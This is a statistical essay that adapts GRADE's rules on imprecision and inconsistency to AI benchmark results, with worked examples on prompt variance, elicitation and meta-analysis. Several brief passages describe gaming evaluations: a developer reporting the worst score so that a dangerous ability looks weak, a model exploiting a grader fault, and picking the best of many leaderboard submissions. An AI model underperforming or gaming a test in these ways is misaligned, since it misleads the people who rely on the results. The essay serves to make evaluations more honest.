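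Scoring rules can exaggerate the effect of prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they scored the open-weight models using a common method, checking which answer option the model assigned the highest probability. Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When another model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

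On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as a model grader did. Answers to individual questions still changed with the prompt template. When human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 hard science questions, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates for only 52% of the questions.

The best-known report of extreme prompt sensitivity is a 2024 paper by Sclar and colleagues, in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. Hua and colleagues argue that earlier findings of this kind are largely due to rigid scoring. Messing's data contain a small example. A fifth MMLU prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers before they were complete. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

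*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing product and policy decisions, reports a swing almost as large. One model's accuracy on 11 cases was 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the finished product's prompt. Under the generic prompt, the models recommended actions, such as a rollback, that were not among the five permitted answers, so the 0% score is weak evidence of the model's judgment.

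Some effects of format are real losses of ability. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares detailed instructions in prose with a requirement to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The requirement lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 28.2 points but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 0.3. The paper attributes Haiku's drop to having to reason and produce the structure at the same time.

Before including prompt variance in a rating, a rater should check how many answers the grader could not parse. If most of a prompt's answers could not be parsed, the evaluator should fix the scoring or drop the prompt. Widening the interval instead would treat a correctable scoring fault as random error.

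### Imprecision or inconsistency

GRADE has no rule for configurations. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues judge inconsistency across studies, and Murad, Wang and Falck-Ytter (2024) add that differences in the studies' designs or participants do not count as inconsistency unless the results differ. A single study therefore can't lose a level of certainty for inconsistency. If an institute tests a model with five prompts, the rater has to decide whether to count the tests as one study or five.

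The case for treating the five prompts as one study, and the variation between them as imprecision, is strongest when other prompts would have worked equally well. The five are then a sample from all suitable prompts, and the variation averages out as more are added. Wang takes this view, counting prompt formatting and the method of extracting answers as further sources of noise in a model's predictions. Treating the prompts as five studies would also overstate the evidence, because they share the same items. A team could make one small test look like a large body of research by running it twenty ways.

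Other choices, such as the scaffold, are deliberate, and there is no obvious population of scaffolds to average over. This is the case for treating configurations separately. Messing treats prompts as a random sample only if they keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. If one scaffold lets the model run code and another does not, that explains the difference in scores, so neither result is rated a level lower because of it.

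Averaging can also hide disagreement between graders. In one part of Messing's ideology test, three AI graders compared pairs of answers. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred answer A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average, 34%, describes none of the three well. Part of the disagreement came from a tendency to choose whichever answer was labeled B. Comparing the graders with human judgments could show which of them to trust, but a wider interval around 34% would not correct this bias.

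The table gives a proposed rule, which extends GRADE.

| What differs | How to treat it | Rating affected |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable prompts used by one evaluator | As a random sample, with its variance in the interval | Imprecision |
| Graders applying the same marking scheme | The same, after checking them against human marks | Imprecision |
| A scaffold, tool or reasoning setting chosen for a reason | Separate results for separate claims | Neither |
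| Results from different evaluators, with no explanation for the gap | As separate studies | Inconsistency |
| Elicitation effort, when the claim is that a model cannot do something | Use the highest genuine score | Neither |

A rater should count each source of variation in only one row. If the claim names the configuration, as in "this product, with its current settings, fails fewer than 5% of these tasks", other configurations don't affect the claim's precision.

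Run variance can look like an effect of the prompt. If a model solves 10, 11, 13 and 14 of the same 60 tasks with four different prompt wordings, its scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. With a run variance of 0.10, four runs of a single wording would typically vary more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so these results are not evidence that wording matters.

Three or four configurations also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three configurations runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With ten configurations, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Messing's safety test used only three graders, so its figure for the variance between graders is rough.

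The rater should also record why an interval crosses the threshold. In medicine, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues calculate each interval with and without an allowance for differences between trials, then compare how many thresholds the two versions cross to help decide whether imprecision or inconsistency is the main concern. For an AI evaluation, a rater can calculate the interval with and without configuration variance. If the narrower interval, which excludes that variance, contains the threshold, the evaluation has too few items. If only the wider interval contains it, the evaluation has too few configurations, and adding items would not help.

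### When the evaluator tested only one configuration

Most reports give results for a single configuration, so the rater can't estimate the variance from them. The rater can instead work out how large it would have to be to change the rating. For a score s on n items and a threshold T outside the ordinary interval, the claim keeps its level as long as the standard deviation between configurations is below

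√(((s − T)/1.96)² − T(1 − T)/n)

If a model solves 12 of 60 tasks, the limit is 8.0 percentage points for the claim "fewer than 40%" and 2.7 points for the claim "fewer than 33%".

The rater then needs a figure from similar evaluations. Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, gives one for scaffolds. Across 17 models and six scaffolds, the effect of a scaffold varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If 3.5 points is a fair guess for the 60 tasks, the claim "fewer than 40%" needs no deduction, but "fewer than 33%" loses a level. The four MMLU wordings differed by much less than 2.7 points, so a rater concerned only about wording might make no deduction from either claim.

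Terminal-Bench's published intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing's reanalysis also included variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Suppose five teams test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Four report a success rate of 5%, and the fifth, with a better scaffold, reports 40%. If the fifth result is sound, the model can succeed 40% of the time, and the other four setups failed to draw out that ability. The claim "this model can't solve more than 20% of these tasks" is therefore false, though the average of 12% would wrongly support it. If five drug trials differed this much for no known reason, raters would instead have less certainty in the average effect.

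The same reasoning applies when one evaluator tries two setups. Suppose a model solves every puzzle in a test with a setup adapted for it, but only 70% with the standard setup.

The adapted result refutes the claim that the model can't solve more than 80% of the puzzles, which someone might make after seeing only the standard result. The standard score of 70% doesn't change that, but it does support a different claim, that the model scores below 80% with the standard setup. The average of the two scores, 85%, doesn't help assess either claim. No deduction for inconsistency is needed, because the difference in setup explains the gap.

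A high score supports a claim only if it reflects the ability the claim is about. The rater should check that the model did not find the answers online or exploit a fault in the grader, and that the scaffold did not contain solutions. A scaffold can legitimately supply planning or memory that the model lacks, but the score then measures the model and scaffold together. That combined ability is the relevant one if the claim is about misuse and an attacker could build the same scaffold.

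A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the team that got it tried hard to elicit that capability. Weak elicitation systematically lowers scores, so a rater should consider it under risk of bias. If scores were still rising when a team ran out of time, the last score is a poor estimate of the model's limit, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee equal elicitation effort either. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that process images, reports that on a visual puzzle task, one expert prompt raised a larger model's score by 12.7 points but lowered a smaller model's by 20.3 points.

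### The best of many configurations

Looking for the highest score creates a problem of its own. An evaluator who tries many configurations and reports the best will pick one that was partly lucky. Messing gives the expected inflation for K equally good configurations as

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, and the first factor is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. This factor is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

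Suppose ten prompts are equally good and the model's true success rate is 20% with each. The evaluator tries each prompt on the same 60 tasks. With a run variance of 0.10, the standard deviation of each score, σ, is 4.1 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 26% on average. A developer who wanted a dangerous ability to look weak could instead report the worst score, which would average about 14%. In both cases the ordinary interval would be centred on the wrong value.

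Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best, as Meta did. The gains are in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating scale, on which a 56-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of matches.

| Votes per model | Human voters | One AI grader, one prompt | Three AI graders, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 45 | 56 | 32 |
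| 3,464 (projected) | 10 | 41 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the gain with human voters, but most of it remains with a single AI grader and prompt, because a developer can still benefit from that grader's particular preferences.

When an evaluator tries several configurations, both luck and real improvement can raise the best score, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from that score alone. Choosing the configuration on one set of items and measuring it on another solves this. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the second score is a fair estimate for that configuration. The second score also suits claims that a model cannot do something.

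### What elicitation experiments should record

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that bases its advice on elicitation on separating the items used for tuning from those used for the final score. The guide recommends an exploratory set of two to five items for learning how the model behaves, and larger sets for tuning and for the final score. The Network advises evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning, and calls tuning on the reported items one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

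Its suggested percentages for dividing the items are only a starting point, since the number of items in the tuning set is usually what matters. An evaluator with thousands of items can tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score, which narrows the interval.

The Network also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, the reason for each change, its effect on the results, and why they kept or discarded each one. The report should state how much reasoning the model could use, which company hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on. Evaluators who tried to bypass the safeguards should describe their methods and results. Without these details, a rater can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer.

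When comparing models, evaluators should keep the scoring the same but let the prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. They should check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and may use several graders and report how often the graders agree. The metric should suit the purpose, for instance average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk.

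The guide covers automated tests of models and leaves agents mostly to other documents, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. It does not require evaluators to repeat the final test with several equally good configurations, so an evaluator can follow all of its advice on elicitation and still report a score for one prompt, with an interval that does not include the variance between configurations.

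The records show a rater how many configurations the evaluator tried, which is K in the inflation formula, and whether the last few changes were still raising the score. If an evaluator keeps no such record and reports the best result on the same items used for tuning, the rater can't estimate the inflation. In that case, the proposed rule is to consider the score under risk of bias and base the deduction for imprecision only on the interval.

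## Disagreement between separate evaluations

When a second team tests the same model and gets a different score, the rater may lower the rating by one level for inconsistency if neither chance nor a known difference between the tests explains the gap.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. GRADE users do not rate a single study down for inconsistency, so most AI results avoid this deduction only because nobody has repeated the test.

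### The random-effects model

Suppose five institutes test the same model, each on 100 exploit tasks of its own, and report success rates of 12%, 15%, 20%, 24% and 29%. Their tasks, scaffolds and graders differ, so there may be no single true rate behind the five scores. The random-effects model gives each evaluation its own true result θᵢ, the score that institute would get with unlimited tasks of the same kind. These true results scatter around a mean μ with variance τ². Each reported score yᵢ scatters around its own θᵢ with sampling variance sᵢ²:

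θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

Here N is a normal distribution, the bell curve. A fixed-effect model sets τ² to zero, which assumes every difference is due to chance. Cochrane's handbook says reviewers should never use a statistical test for heterogeneity to choose between the two models, because the test can miss real differences when there are few studies.

The statistic Q measures how far the scores lie from their weighted mean ȳ, relative to sampling error:

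Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)², with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

If k evaluations share one true result, Q averages k − 1. Any excess over that number suggests real differences, and two further statistics build on it:

τ² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ))

I² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / Q)

τ² estimates how much the true results vary, and its square root τ is in the same units as the scores. I² is the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain. (This formula for τ² is the simplest of several. Cochrane's software now uses a more accurate method by default.)

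For the five institutes, a common sampling variance of 0.20 × 0.80/100 gives each score a standard error of 4 percentage points. Q is then 11.6, compared with an average of 4 expected from chance alone. τ is 5.5 percentage points and I² is 66%. The mean success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 26%.

That interval describes only the mean. The prediction interval shows where the true result of a sixth, similar institute would probably fall:

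M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the estimated mean, SE(M) is its standard error, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (2.78 for five evaluations). The prediction interval is 2.5% to 37.5%. If hundreds of institutes contributed results with the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still be about 9% to 31%.

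The random-effects model also gives small tests more influence on the mean. If a model scores about 50%, a test with 10,000 items normally gets 500 times the weight of one with 20 items. With a τ of 5 points, it gets only about six times the weight, because even a huge test measures only one institute's true result. The extra weight on small tests is a problem if evaluators publish them mainly when the results are striking.

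### GRADE's procedure for inconsistency

Reviewers choose which measure to compare before they look at the results. For outcomes that either happen or don't, Guyatt and colleagues use relative effects, because these vary less between groups of patients than absolute effects do. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. A filter that stops half of all successful attacks cuts the success rate from 40% to 20% against skilled attackers and from 4% to 2% against novices. The absolute effects of 20 and 2 percentage points look inconsistent, but the relative effect is the same. When evaluations report only a success rate, with no baseline, reviewers can only compare the rates themselves.

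Reviewers also write down, in advance, a few characteristics that might explain differences between studies. They then work through these questions:

1. Do the point estimates differ by an important amount, and do their confidence intervals overlap only a little? If not, there is no deduction.
2. Do most point estimates lie on the same side of the threshold? If so, there is no deduction.
3. Does a credible subgroup effect, named in advance, explain the difference? If so, the reviewers report each subgroup separately and rate each one.
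4. If nothing explains it, they take off one level. Guyatt and colleagues consider a second level so rarely justified that users of Core GRADE need not think about it.

One example is a set of 13 trials of a local anaesthetic injected around the knee during replacement surgery. Patients rated their pain afterwards on a 100 mm scale. The injection reduced pain by 14 mm on average, but the trials ranged from no effect to a reduction of 36 mm, and I² was 94.5%. The claim that the injection reduces pain at all loses no levels for inconsistency, because 12 of the 13 trials found a reduction. The claim that it reduces pain by at least 10 mm, the smallest difference that matters to patients, loses one level, because eight trials found a reduction that large and five did not.

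The same method applies to the five institutes' scores. The confidence intervals of the lowest and highest scores, 7–20% and 21–39%, don't overlap, so the rater next checks which side of the claim's threshold each score falls on. All five scores are below 30%, so the claim "fewer than 30%" keeps its level. Only three are below 22%, so the claim "fewer than 22%" loses a level unless a subgroup explains the disagreement.

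Cochrane advises reviewers who find severe heterogeneity to check first that the data are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, shows why this matters for AI by describing a score of 100% for the model Gemma-4 that counted only the two answers the software could parse. With standardised prompting, extraction and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. A rater who took the 100% at face value would mistake a difference in counting for a contradiction between evaluations.

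### Why I² misleads for AI results

I² depends heavily on the number of items, so it is not a ready-made measure of disagreement. The table shows the formulas' results for pairs of evaluations with separate items.

| Scores | Items in each evaluation | Q | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% and 84% | 10,000 | 14.2 | 93% | 1.4 points |
| 82% and 84% | 100 | 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 45% and 60% | 20 | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

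With 10,000 items, sampling error is so small that a two-point gap makes up nearly all the variation. I² is therefore 93%, even though the gap is irrelevant to a claim such as "more than 75%". In the last row, the zeros mean only that 20 items are too few to distinguish a real difference from chance, and the true results could be equal or 30 points apart. The rater should take off a level for imprecision if the claim is "more than half", and should not describe the two evaluations as consistent.

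Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed that I² can increase with study size even when the underlying variation between studies stays constant. They simulated this by adding patients to 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. I² rose from 18.6% with the original sizes to 84.8% with 16 times the precision and 96.0% with 64 times, while the estimates of τ², the variance between trials, moved up and down by chance. I² also increased with study size in a separate sample of 157 published meta-analyses.

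AI evaluators can add items much more cheaply than doctors can recruit patients, so large benchmarks will often produce an I² above 90%. Fixed cut-offs are therefore a poor basis for a deduction. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a 2026 review of methods, finds no theoretical justification for the common limit of 50%. I² can also be biased when there are few studies, which is usual even in medicine. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys of Cochrane reviews in which the median meta-analysis had between three and seven studies.

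Medical reviewers still make this mistake. Eachempati and Guyatt (2026), in *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision*, reworked four published or draft meta-analyses. In two of them I² was high, but the point estimates were similar and on the same side of the threshold, and their confidence intervals overlapped, so rating down for inconsistency was not justified. Eachempati and Guyatt also recommend stating how serious a concern is within its category, so that readers can tell a borderline deduction from a clear one.

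### The prediction interval and the threshold

A better test is whether the true result of another similar evaluation could fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The prediction interval shows this in the units of the claim. It also suits many claims about AI, because a company that deploys a model will use its own prompts, tools and tasks, and the average over past evaluators doesn't describe any particular set-up.

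A review of chatbots shows how much the choice of interval matters. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026) pooled 39 studies with question sets ranging from 7 clinical cases to 1,461 exam questions. The mean accuracy was 63.7%, with a confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1% and a prediction interval from 30% to 92%. I² was 91.5%, and τ² was 0.0287 on a transformed scale, which few readers could interpret without the prediction interval. The confidence interval shows that chatbots averaged more than half marks across these studies, but the prediction interval extends well below 50%, so a given chatbot might not get half marks on a new set of dental questions.

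Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest also reporting the expected share of comparable studies whose true result lies beyond a threshold. They calculate it from the same t-distribution as the prediction interval. By this calculation, about 9% of institutes similar to the five would have a true success rate above 30%.

This test is stricter than GRADE's. All five institutes scored below 30%, so under GRADE the claim "fewer than 30%" keeps its certainty level, even though the prediction interval extends to 37.5%. The knee-surgery trials show the same conflict. Recalculating from their published results gives a τ of about 9 mm and a prediction interval from 34 mm less pain to 6 mm more. That interval includes zero effect, but Guyatt and colleagues would not lower the certainty level when using zero effect as the threshold.

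Murad, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains of GRADE*, rated imprecision and inconsistency together in 2,516 Cochrane meta-analyses by comparing the prediction interval with decision thresholds. The combined rating lowered certainty by the same number of levels as two separate ratings in 59% of cases, by more levels in 27% and by fewer in 14%. They want further testing before reviewers adopt the method. GRADE's latest guidance on inconsistency does not include prediction intervals, as Siemens and colleagues note, so using them for AI evaluations goes beyond that guidance.

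It is easier to choose between GRADE's procedure and the prediction interval once the claim is explicit. GRADE's procedure suits a claim about the average of a set of evaluations, for which the prediction interval is too demanding. The prediction interval suits a claim about a new set-up, for which five scores below 30% are weaker evidence than they appear. Neither test suits a claim that a model cannot do something, because a single sound high score would refute it.

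Prediction intervals also need enough evaluations to be useful. For the two scores of 82% and 84% on 10,000 items, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from about 62% to more than 100%. Siemens and colleagues consider five studies enough for a narrow question if the studies are large and similar, but prefer at least ten for broader questions. Even with 22 trials of exercise for heart failure, the prediction interval for quality of life ran from a 20-point improvement to a 5-point deterioration. It ran from a 15-point improvement to almost no change with the lowest plausible τ², and from a 26-point improvement to an 11-point deterioration with the highest.

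The prediction interval's 95% coverage is also an average over many meta-analyses, so *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even when a method achieves the right average. With two to four evaluations, a rater should omit the prediction interval and follow GRADE in checking where the point estimates lie relative to the threshold.

### When a subgroup explains the difference

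Any two evaluations differ in dozens of ways, so it is easy to find an explanation for their disagreement after the fact. Guyatt and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on whoever claims a subgroup effect. They recommend at most three hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. For example, reviewers of HIV treatment in patients with tuberculosis predicted that starting early would be worse for those with the weakest immune systems. The results, if anything, suggested the opposite. If the reviewers had not written down their prediction, they could have presented that pattern as a discovery.

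Credibility also depends on whether chance could produce the difference and whether the comparison is within studies or between them. In trials of beta blockers for heart failure, each reduction of five heartbeats per minute went with an 18% lower risk of death. The P value was 0.006, so chance alone would rarely produce a relationship this strong. But the reviewers had tested 12 hypotheses, and the trials that slowed the heart more may have differed in other ways. Guyatt and colleagues rate the credibility as moderate, which is enough to present separate results. If it were low, they would report and rate only the combined evidence.

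Comparing results from separate AI studies can be misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, pooled 28 evaluations of how often chatbots diagnosed eye conditions correctly. The average was 59%, with an I² of 94.5%, and I² stayed above 80% in most groups when the results were split by model, medical specialty or type of input. GPT-4 averaged 56%, while the older GPT-3.5 averaged 65%. The most likely reason is that different studies gave the two models different cases. In the dental review, both models answered the three largest question sets, and GPT-4 scored 13 to 19 points higher on each.

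The table lists hypotheses that a rater could fix before collecting results. They are proposals, not GRADE rules.

| Characteristic | Predicted direction | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Models score higher with more tools and more steps | One evaluator runs both scaffolds on the same items |
| Evaluator | Developers report higher scores than outsiders for abilities they advertise, and lower ones for dangerous abilities | Both test the same model version on the same items |
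| Scoring rule | Lenient rules give higher scores | Someone rescores the same answers under both rules |

When raters can be confident that a factor matters, Guyatt and colleagues advise asking separate questions from the start. Model version is such a factor, so each version should get its own claim and its own rating.

Rescoring the same answers gives especially clear evidence of why two evaluations disagree. In the cybersecurity audit, Llama-3.3 tried to name the hacking group behind each of 50 attacks. It got 44% right if only exact matches counted and 70% if related groups counted too. The benchmark had no stated official rule. If two evaluators chose different rules and got scores 26 points apart, a rater who reports a result for each rule would not need to deduct anything for the gap.

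Medical reviewers are sceptical of explanations for disagreement partly because relative treatment effects seldom differ between groups of patients. Scaffolds and scoring rules are known to change AI scores, so a rater can accept them as explanations on somewhat weaker evidence. But reports often omit the details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. When the settings are missing, the rater can't test the explanation and should treat the disagreement as unexplained. Evaluators can then regain the lost rating level by publishing the settings.

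### Evaluations that share items, graders or scores

The formulas above assume that sampling errors are independent. This assumption is usually safe in medicine, because different trials enrol different patients. But AI evaluators often use the same public benchmark, so a set of items that happens to be easy raises all their scores.

Shared items make the average look too precise. If five evaluators all use the 50 tasks from the earlier example, and nothing else differs, they have repeated one test five times. The average still has a standard error of 5.8 points as an estimate for all similar tasks, but treating the five results as independent would give 3.2.

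Sharing tasks can also hide inconsistency between evaluations. Suppose two evaluators run the same 50 tasks once each and report 44% and 58%. The usual sampling variance gives an I² of 50%, but it includes luck in the choice of tasks, which can't explain a gap on identical tasks. With only the run variance of 0.10 per task, I² is 80%, and the 14-point gap exceeds the 12-point limit for chance differences between runs.

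Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It used one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
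| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used an outside result that the company endorsed. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. However, the test could not have detected small overstatements, because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points and a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, since both sides used the same questions. Six of the eight gaps favour the developer, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. These pairs of scores agree closely enough that the developer's score needs no deduction when a claim's threshold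 is several points away.

Separate evaluations sometimes appear to agree because one copied its scores from another. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight reran every comparison model under one set-up, and eight included a test by a third party. A copied score repeats an existing evaluation, so a rater should trace each score to its origin and count it once. Evaluators who use the same AI grader may also agree because they share its mistakes.

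Multilevel models deal with several results from one study. They split the variation between true results into a part that all results from study j share, uⱼ, and a part specific to each result, vᵢⱼ:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combined 20 studies of software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, using a model that separates differences between studies, differences within studies and sampling error. Average accuracy was 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%. Differences between studies accounted for about 71% of the variation and differences within studies for 29%. Results from the same study were therefore closely similar, so a tenth result from one laboratory added much less information than a first result from another.

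The eye-diagnosis review described its 28 evaluations as independent, although they came from only 17 studies. If its variation split in the same proportions, the design effect would be about 1.5, and the 28 evaluations would provide as much information as roughly 19 independent ones. The dental review also entered each model from a study separately.

A team can also apply the random-effects model to its own tasks, but τ² then measures variation between those tasks rather than between separate evaluations. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) treats each task as a study when measuring how worked examples in the prompt affect accuracy. The examples lowered accuracy by 12.8 points in economics and raised it by 13.1 points in geoscience, with I² values of 91% and 95%. Because these figures describe only one team's tasks, they don't indicate what another team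 would find.

The model above also does not cover a benchmark that many studies share, because the same items then appear in several studies. Analyzing such a benchmark requires results for each item and a regression with separate terms for items and evaluators, like the one Messing uses for prompts and graders.

### Meta-regression and models that are soon replaced

Meta-regression tests whether a characteristic of the evaluations, xᵢ, predicts their true results:

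θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ

The characteristic can be a category, such as the type of scaffold, or a quantity, such as the number of steps the model may take. β₁ is the change in the true result for each unit of x, and uᵢ is the remaining unexplained variation. Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and cites a rule of thumb of ten studies for each characteristic.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared how well language models and people persuade others. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, and I² was 76%. A prediction interval calculated from their I² and sample sizes runs from about −0.21 to 0.25, so either side could have a small advantage in a new setting despite the near-zero average.

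Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model used, the topic, and the format (a conversation or a single message) explained the variation between studies. Each explained little alone, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation, and I² fell to 36%. However, the combined analysis estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and its results implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. All the GPT-3 results came from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations, so only four GPT-4 results, from two studies, could separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may be overfitted to the quirks of these studies. A rater should not use it to cancel a deduction for inconsistency.

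AI models also change faster than evidence about them accumulates, whereas a drug stays the same for decades while trials build up. Dashti and colleagues searched for studies in January 2025 and published in May 2026, and the model they encountered most often was ChatGPT-4. Restricting a review to one current model usually leaves too few evaluations for a prediction interval, while pooling several generations gives a result that doesn't describe any particular model.

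One way around this is to pool a difference that may be similar across models, such as the developer's score minus an outside tester's. The eight gaps in Epoch AI's comparison average 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the next developer's gap comes from the same distribution, it should fall between about −3.5 and 4.8 points. A developer's score of 90% on GPQA Diamond would then imply an Epoch AI score between about 85% and 94%, which would support a claim of "more than 80%" without a second evaluation.

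That estimate covers one multiple-choice benchmark. Tests of agents involve many more choices of tools, time limits and scaffolds, so the gaps between evaluations are probably larger and have to be measured separately. The data for this will be harder to get. Reuel and colleagues found that agentic benchmarks had the largest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

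## From statistics to a rating by fixed rules

Two raters can agree on every interval and variance and still reach different ratings. If one pools four evaluations immediately and the other first looks for reasons the results differ, they may rate different evidence. Fixed rules prevent this by setting the order of the steps and the cut-off at each one.

### The procedure

The procedure below is a proposed extension of GRADE, not guidance from the Working Group, and it covers only imprecision and inconsistency.

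1. Before seeing any results, write down the claim: the kind of task, the elicitation it covers, the number of attempts and the threshold. Choose an interval method, such as two-sided 95% Wilson intervals. List at most three characteristics that might explain disagreement, each with a predicted direction.
2. Collect the evaluations. Count copied scores once, remove runs in which the model cheated, and correct scoring faults.
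3. If the claim is about what the model can or cannot do, keep only the evaluation with the highest genuine score, measured on items that nobody used for tuning, and skip steps 5 and 7.
4. Calculate an interval for each evaluation that covers chance in the items, the runs, and any interchangeable prompts and graders.
5. Test the explanations from step 1. If one is credible, split the evaluations into groups and rate a separate claim for each.
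6. Pool the evaluations in each group as if they shared one true result. If the estimate contradicts the claim, rate the opposite claim instead. Take off one level for imprecision if the interval includes the threshold, two if it also includes a second threshold that would change the decision, and three if its ends support very different conclusions.
7. Pool again with the random-effects model, which allows true results to differ between evaluations. Disagreement counts if two evaluations' estimates each lie outside the other's interval. Take off one level for inconsistency if, in addition, at least a quarter of the items come from evaluations on the far side of the threshold, or if the random-effects interval includes the threshold and the interval from step 6 does not.
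8. Write a reason for each level taken off, and state how close the decision was.

Steps 1 and 5 follow Core GRADE closely. Step 3, the paired intervals, the overlap test and the limit of a quarter are new. GRADE reviewers judge overlap by eye. Guyatt and colleagues decline to give firm rules for I², but suggest that reviewers will seldom see serious inconsistency when it is below 30%.

### Four evaluations of one model

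Suppose a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 20% of a class of dangerous tasks, with one attempt at each. Four teams have tested the model, each on its own tasks.

| Team | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| B | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8.1% to 26.1% |
| C | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| D | 21 of 70 | 30% | 20.5% to 41.5% |

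In total, the model solved 40 of 220 tasks, or 18.2%, with an interval from 13.6% to 23.8%. The estimate is below 20%, so the rater still rates the developer's claim. But the interval includes 20%, so the rater lowers the claim's rating by one level for imprecision.

The teams also disagree by more than chance would normally produce. Q is 10.1. If all four teams shared one true rate, Q would average 3 and would be this high only about 2% of the time. I² is 70%, and the estimated standard deviation between the teams' true rates is 8 percentage points. The estimates from teams A and D each lie outside the other's interval. Team D's result is above the threshold and accounts for 32% of the tasks, so the claim's rating drops another level for inconsistency.

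The claim has now lost two levels. If the rating started at high, it is now low at best, and problems with bias, indirectness or publication could lower it further.

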